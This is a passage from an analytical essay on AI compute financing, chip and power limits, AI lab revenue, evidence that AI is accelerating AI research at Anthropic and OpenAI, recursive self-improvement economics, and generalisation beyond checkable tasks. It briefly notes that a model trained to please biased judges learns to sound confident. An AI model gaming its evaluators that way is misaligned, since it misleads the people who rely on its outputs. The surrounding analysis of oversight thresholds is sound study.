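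If spending and cash were both $770 billion in 2026 and kept growing at those rates, the companies would have to find about $360 billion elsewhere in 2027, $1.1 trillion in 2028 and $4.7 trillion in 2030. They can borrow or sell shares, and Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

Investors have been willing to lend large sums for AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The largest part was $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion, which has no such promise and is repaid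 after the rest, pays 8.5%.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for 2027, when the gap is hundreds of billions of dollars. It is less clear for 2029. These loans were cheap partly because of guarantees from Broadcom and Google, and companies like these can guarantee tens of billions of dollars of a customer's debt more easily than trillions.

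### Chips, electricity, data and delay

Laboratories' compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that even the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, industry spending would have to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

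Later figures make the supply look slightly tighter. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, however, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

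The main bottlenecks in producing AI chips in 2025 were fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the logic chips, rather than the logic chips themselves, which do the calculations, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The cost of renting AI chips had been falling about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the first months of 2026, as Todd noted. A rise like that means buyers were limited by the supply of computing rather than by money.

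Later in the decade, the machines that make chips may become the main limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Their share can double only once more, and then output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks that from 2029 ASML might be able to support only 20% more chips each year, even at maximum output. He bases his example of 50% growth on that figure and on chips improving by 30% a year. He also points out that TSMC invested only $150 billion in the past five years, so an industry earning trillions could afford to expand it. But the factories and lithography machines would still take years to build.

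Building enough power plants is a bigger problem for AI companies than the cost of electricity. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, doubling all running costs, including electricity, would make the centre only about a tenth more expensive. Companies can therefore outbid most other users of power. But Todd estimates that AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level, so a tenfold increase would take 40% or more. The US would have to build many more power plants, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers could prevent that.

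The largest single training runs will probably need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, according to a forecast by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would grow from 1.1 to 16 gigawatts in a little over three years, so meeting the forecast would require growth to continue at its present rate but not to speed up.

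Large sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more usual. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years. If companies want to see how well one generation of models performs before they pay for a much larger site, longer building times will slow the growth of compute even when money and power are available.

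In its first full study of these limits, in 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered power, chips, data and what it called the "latency wall", which exists because some steps in training have to wait for others, so beyond a certain point more chips can't finish the job any sooner. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. At fourfold annual growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach that size in late 2029, so the physical limits leave room for about three more years of the trend.

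Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion a year later. Its list of the most credible causes of a change in the trend included chips, energy, investors losing confidence, tight regulation, and AI taking over much of the research, but not data or latency. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts more weight on data. It argues that after 2027 to 2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly and there will be no more natural text to add, so matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's launch would take 20 to 25 years. Reinforcement learning partly makes up for the lack of text, because a model can produce new training material by solving problems and keeping the correct solutions. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of good text could still matter for other kinds of work.

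### Whether customers will keep spending more

Physical limits would allow rapid growth until about 2029, but only if somebody pays for it. Borrowing can cover a few years, after which customers have to pay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), so the company spent a little under 60% of its revenue on compute. It can keep quadrupling its compute bill as long as its revenue roughly quadruples too.

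Revenue was growing that fast until the summer of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. If it tripled every year, it would match the current size of the world economy in about six years. The paper uses this calculation to show that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have transformed the economy, and does not offer it as a forecast. Todd thinks revenue of $10 trillion a year would probably require something close to AGI, and revenue would reach that level around 2030 if it tripled every year.

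The autumn was worse for OpenAI. Its revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by about 50% in the previous quarter. Insiders told the newspaper that customers had not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI also cut the target of its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. Its expected cash losses for the year rose to $45 billion, 80% above its earlier plan. Still, it is not about to run out of money, since a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance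 sheet.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist Quiggin (2026) asked whether total spending on AI might level off. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the price of computing halves and people use twice as much, they spend the same as before, and the elasticity is 1. If they use three times as much, spending rises by half, and if they use only 50% more, it falls by a quarter. Quiggin wrote that for decades the elasticity for computing has been so close to 1 that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If that continues, AI could transform coding and mathematics while most of the money invested in data centres is lost. He thought this was "looking a bit more plausible" than AI taking over the economy, but added that no one could tell for sure. He also linked to a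 chart by Paul Kedrosky of flattening spending on tokens.

OpenAI's two flat months are weak evidence for Quiggin's view. Several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and Google's newest model was taking market share, so customers may have moved their spending elsewhere instead of limiting it. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. However, revenue growth across both leading companies showed milder signs of slowing. You and Bye noted that the companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, but they considered the difference too uncertain to rely on.

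Elasticity describes what happens when the same product gets cheaper, but AI models have also been getting better. A model that can finish a month-long project will attract buyers that a cheaper chatbot would not. You and Bye compared this to a series of S-curves, in which each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption. On that view, revenue will keep growing quickly only if models keep improving quickly. Progress needs the compute that revenue pays for, so a setback to either would weaken the other.

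That makes Todd's date for a possible slowdown less certain than the physical limits alone would suggest. Chips and power could probably support the present trend until 2028 or 2029, but if customers stopped increasing their spending in 2027, investors would have little reason to cover a $1 trillion gap in 2028. The slowdown would then begin before the date Hassabis gave for AGI. If revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic triples again, it will reach about $315 billion a year in August 2027. If spending follows the trend Epoch AI projects, the hyperscalers will invest more than $1 trillion that year.

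## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If money and chips start to limit AI progress around 2028, companies could keep up the pace by having AI do more of the research. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce better AI. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback. Hassabis's third claim, that the present is near the start of the steep part, also depends largely on it, because feedback is the main mechanism that could turn a gradual rise into a sudden one.

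### From faster engineers to AI that builds AI

Hassabis's "soft self-improvement", in which people still direct the work, is a weak form of this feedback. It can speed up research only until the work done by people limits the overall pace. Recursive self-improvement would remove that limit because AI would do that work too.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), people at the company wrote the code themselves until about 2023. Over the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots, and then agents began to write and edit whole files. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported.

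Anthropic did not regard this as recursive self-improvement. It wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals. METR similarly found in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). So self-improvement at Anthropic was still soft in October 2026, but it could already have been speeding up progress considerably.

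### What eight times as much code is worth

Faster coding may not speed up AI research very much, because coding is only part of the work. If researchers spent half their time coding, making coding instantaneous would at most double the pace of research, since the other half of their work would take as long as before. Making coding eight times as fast would speed up research by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8.

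The argument assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, checked this assumption against Anthropic's figures. If the proportions were fixed, extra code would be useless without extra thinking, and sensible researchers would never write more than twice as much code as before. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a likely reason that one of them gave METR. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and with AI they try far more ideas.

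Kwa therefore used a standard formula from economics in which code can partly replace other work. Research output equals C^β × N^(1−β), where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and researchers produce eight times as much code but do the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83, as if each researcher worked 2.83 times as fast.

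The answer hardly changes if code substitutes for other work more or less easily than this formula assumes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. For each value of σ, Kwa worked out what would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
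| 1 (the formula above) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for researchers' other work, they must have moved most of their time to that work, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they must have spent more time coding, so a smaller speed-up was enough. The two effects nearly cancel.

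The code count is the weaker part of the analysis. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, not eightfold. Kwa then gets a researcher speed-up of between 1.8 and 2.1, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, and some of Anthropic's code is for products, not research. If AI made the code 1.5 times as long, and half of what remained after correcting for length were worthless, the real increase would be 2.7-fold and the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.6.

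Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, which some colleagues at METR disputed. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times that spring. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, so wordier code probably explains little of the later increase, which supports part of Kwa's case.

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa used a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research would require them to work about 3.5 times as fast. AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. If those account for half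 of progress, making research 1.77 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Asking researchers and timing them

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than Kwa's. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained why Greenblatt doubted that number. If he had believed it, he would have expected powerful AI much sooner. He suggested asking employees who had thought carefully about the question, and allowing for low-value tasks they would not have done without AI. By October, staff in informal emoji polls said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

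People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributed part of that gap to the developers' inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff in 2026. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to support the opposite conclusion, that its AI was not close to automating research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed about the risk but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI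 could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

A randomized trial avoids the problem of self-assessment. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out only four months later, and eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But the trial covered a single task with a measurable result to improve, the kind of work that suits AI best. It also compared one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

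### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public evidence leaves out models that companies use internally before release or never release. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, lists signs from inside AI companies among the indicators to watch. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed look at such signs so far.

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

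Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. METR considered the link between those tasks and broader abilities uncertain.

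The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

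The unreleased models make a lasting speedup more believable. Mowshowitz, the blogger thezvi, had argued that Mythos Preview's size explained its lead. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observed that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress. The later internal models do not fit that pattern. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

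The published data alone make an acceleration likely but don't establish a doubling. METR's figure of two also rests on evidence that readers can't examine. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

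METR's judgement still deserves weight, partly because its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He also wrote that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for another model.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out one explanation, faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

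Companies also use compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under Greenblatt's rule, if labour and experimental compute increase by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

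This objection works only if Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster after October 2025 than before, since growth at the old rate can't explain a change of pace. It also depends on what "due to AI" means, because AI may have been the reason Anthropic bought the extra compute. The distinction between more compute and faster researchers still matters for the future, because Anthropic needs more money and chips to keep increasing its compute for experiments, while speeding up researchers takes less of both.

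Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Larger training runs contribute part of AI progress and have not sped up, so better software must make up the whole difference. If software used to supply half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.
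2. Software research needs both labour and compute. If they matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra estimated, it must be about tenfold.

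Ten is close to the 12 from the staff polls, but far above Kwa's 2.5. Part of the gap may be real growth, since Kwa used data from the spring and counted only the effect of coding agents. A smaller acceleration in progress would also explain the gap. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's comparison with all developers, and software supplies half of it, then software is improving 1.8 times as fast. By Cotra's square-root rule, that takes about 3.2 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. So the lower estimate of progress fits the data on code better than the higher one.

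### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

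Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

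Anthropic then wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected future models to do, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in practice.

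The decision shows that Anthropic takes the feedback seriously enough to apply its own policy. It adds little evidence that progress has already doubled, because the policy also counts expected progress.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace would be a large change, but it would not by itself lead to a runaway. That depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Economists describe this with an equation that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) traces to work by Jones in 1995:

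dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

A is the level of the software, measured so that doubling A halves the compute needed for the same result. R is research effort. The exponent b represents how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c how much extra effort helps. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^c/A^b. As A rises, growth slows unless R rises too. When people do the research, companies have to keep adding staff and computers just to keep growth steady.

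Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much of it, perhaps because the same chips can run twice as many copies. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(c−b). If c is larger than b, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Researchers usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = c/b. The table uses illustrative values, with b at 0.4 and a first doubling that takes four months.

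| c | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | about 7% quicker | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 1 | the same | 40 months |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | about 7% slower | 56 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. In the first row, a doubling then takes half as long as it did at the start, while in the last row it takes twice as long. The equation predicts infinite growth after five years in the first row, but growth accelerates gently for most of that time. An abrupt takeoff requires a much higher r. If c were 0.8, r would be 2, each doubling would take 24% less time than the last, and predicted growth would become infinite in under 17 months.

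Nobody knows r precisely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected existing estimates of the quantities that determine the strength of the feedback. Their rough calculation suggested that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They also warned that AI could improve at the narrow tasks in AI research benchmarks without improving at most other valuable work, in which case even strong feedback would not lead directly to AGI.

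Past growth also gives a rough value for r, because when growth is steady, software doubles r times for every doubling of research effort. Todd estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year. OpenAI's staff grew about 78% a year between 2021 and 2025, and Kwa estimated that compute grew threefold a year. Greenblatt's rule combines the staff and compute figures to give growth in research effort of about 2.25-fold a year, which makes r about 1.35.

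That looks high enough for runaway growth, but AI can supply only the labour for research. If compute for experiments stayed fixed, doubling the quality of the software would raise research effort by 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), and r would have to exceed about 1.8 for growth to accelerate. The inputs are too uncertain to show whether r is that high. If algorithms had improved 4.4-fold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 1.8.

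The outcome depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could replace compute fairly easily. When they assumed that researchers must run experiments on the scale of the latest models, labour could not replace compute, and a shortage of compute would stop an explosion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute for experiments as the only input, partly to keep the model simple. Taken literally, this assumption implies that adding millions of AI researchers would not speed up progress.

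Better software can partly make up for limited compute, since experiments then need less of it. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a small model, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that quality. This helps less if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, because researchers then need bigger experiments each year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

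Feedback too weak for a runaway could still produce the doubling that METR reported. If r is 1.35, AI does all the research labour, and compute keeps tripling every year, then under the equation software progress settles at about 2.4 times its old rate. Cotra warned in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but that extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds instead of levelling off.

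AI's help might also give only a temporary boost. Some observers say that research agents find only the easy improvements. In response, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compared an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. A new robot would quickly clear the branches within its reach, and the harvest would then slow until a taller robot arrived. The equation also implies that the boost fades. If b is 0.4 and software normally improves threefold a year, a single increase in research effort that doubles the pace of software progress leaves it only about 1.5 times as fast as normal after one year and 1.3 times after two.

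Anthropic's faster pace began around October 2025, so the next year or two should help show which of these possibilities is right. If AI gave a single boost, the pace should fall back noticeably by late 2027. If the feedback is real but limited by compute, the pace should stay around two or three times the old rate as long as compute keeps growing. Only a pace that keeps rising without a matching rise in compute growth would suggest that AI's improvement had begun to sustain itself.

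## Whether gains on checkable tasks add up to general intelligence

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Other measurements are similarly limited, because the steepest gains have come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, including many whose results no program can score. Unless the gains spread to those abilities, trends in checkable work don't indicate that AGI is coming.

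### Why training favours checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a huge number of attempts. If a program's tests take a minute to run, one computer can score about half a million attempts in a year. It may take six months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, which allows two scores a year.

Developers can ask people or other AI models to judge the work instead, but such judgements are noisy. Suppose a judge picks the better of two essays 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If judges like this made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of about 40 of them would be right 90% of the time. But if they all favoured confident prose, adding more judges would not correct that bias, and a model trained to please them would learn to sound confident.

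The forum post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this problem for AI models that rate philosophical arguments, which need several runs to get a stable rating. The post's remedy is to ask the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and average the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A model that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 7 gives a rating of 6.5 every time. This removes the randomness but doesn't correct any errors in the model's taste.

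Some skills will probably still carry over from checkable tasks to other work. A model that has learned to plan, notice its mistakes and try another approach while fixing software can do the same when writing a legal brief. But a training task with an answer key comes with the question already chosen, so it gives the model little practice in deciding which questions are worth asking.

METR saw roughly this pattern in the first half of 2026. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* says that agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling an adversary. Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Yet the same model had solved some software tasks that no public model METR had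 tested could solve.

### METR's tests of judgement

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks meant to test judgement directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, wrote that the staff considered none of them useful. It also wrote that METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

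These two results seem to conflict, but they probably measure different things. A design can be just about acceptable without being worth months of a research group's time to build. Faisal (2026) interprets the results this way in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describing promising work that METR could not use. The zero would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals METR's staff find useful, since researchers also discard many of their own ideas. The change in grade is better evidence about progress, and it shows models improving at a task that has no answer key.

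In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. METR probably used a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which it had already included in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Researchers at Redwood Research built LMCA from 560 short texts, each taking a position on a contested subject such as decision theory or the risks of AI. They collected 1,461 arguments against those positions and rated them by hand. A model rates the same arguments. Epoch AI explains that the model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. A model whose ratings were unrelated to the experts' would score about 0.

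The design doesn't require anyone to know whether a philosophical position is true, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that an argument for it is bad. Experts still disagree somewhat, so the researchers estimate that even ideal ratings would score only about 85. They based this estimate partly on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated separately and then discussed for seven to eight hours.

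*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, such as whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the others for 20% each, so the practical ceiling is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. It must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, since full marks on the other two tests would contribute only 40 points.

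Scores on the index had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. Comparing this straight line with time horizons, which double every few months, cannot show which ability is improving faster, because the index measures a correlation, which has a maximum, while time horizons have no upper limit. Lewis raised this problem with units.

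One weakness of LMCA as a measure of judgement is that a single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of its 1,461 arguments. A model therefore scores well by agreeing with Cooper and a few colleagues, and other philosophers might rate the arguments differently. Judging an argument is also easier than finding a new one. METR has few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", according to Faisal.

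### Untidy work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own staff give a larger sample of work that nobody designed as a test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of assignments that agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

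We can roughly repeat METR's calculation with these figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's curve through them. On this estimate, agents had an even chance of success on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The gains on checkable tasks do seem to be reaching ordinary research work, though performance there started much lower and is improving somewhat more slowly.

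On the same curves, though, the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both numbers are rough because they are extrapolated far beyond the data, but Faisal also gives 16 minutes as an adjusted figure for OpenAI. Naam looked at 80% success, which may explain why he found such slow growth in OpenAI's data. Agents became much more likely to finish a half-day task, but the tasks people could trust them to do unsupervised were not much longer than before.

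Whether a computer can check the result explains only part of the unevenness. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. A computer can test that code in many ways. Agents may struggle to write it because it has to fit into a large system with unwritten requirements, though the success rates alone do not establish the cause.

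In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, agents would finish a three-day assignment about one time in six. Both statements can be true, since well-defined tasks are presumably easier than the average assignment, but "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the intern succeeds. OpenAI said that people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

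### Two proofs

The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence that training on checkable tasks produces more than routine skill. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

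The agents found and wrote the proof, but people disagree about where its central method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that somebody else had started, which is still a great feat but not the same as coming up with the plan themselves.

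People were more clearly involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where an Anthropic mathematician worked with Claude. Unlike AlphaGo, which could only play Go, Claude is a general-purpose model, but we can't tell from the proof how far it would have got alone.

These systems clearly do more than repeat what people have already worked out. It is harder to judge from the proofs how good they are at other kinds of thinking. In both cases people had stated the problem long before and agreed on what would settle it. A mathematician can also break a proof into small steps and check each one. Someone who runs a hospital or chooses a research programme lacks these advantages. The models that did so well at mathematics were also worse than experts at rating arguments in philosophy.

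### Different bars for AGI

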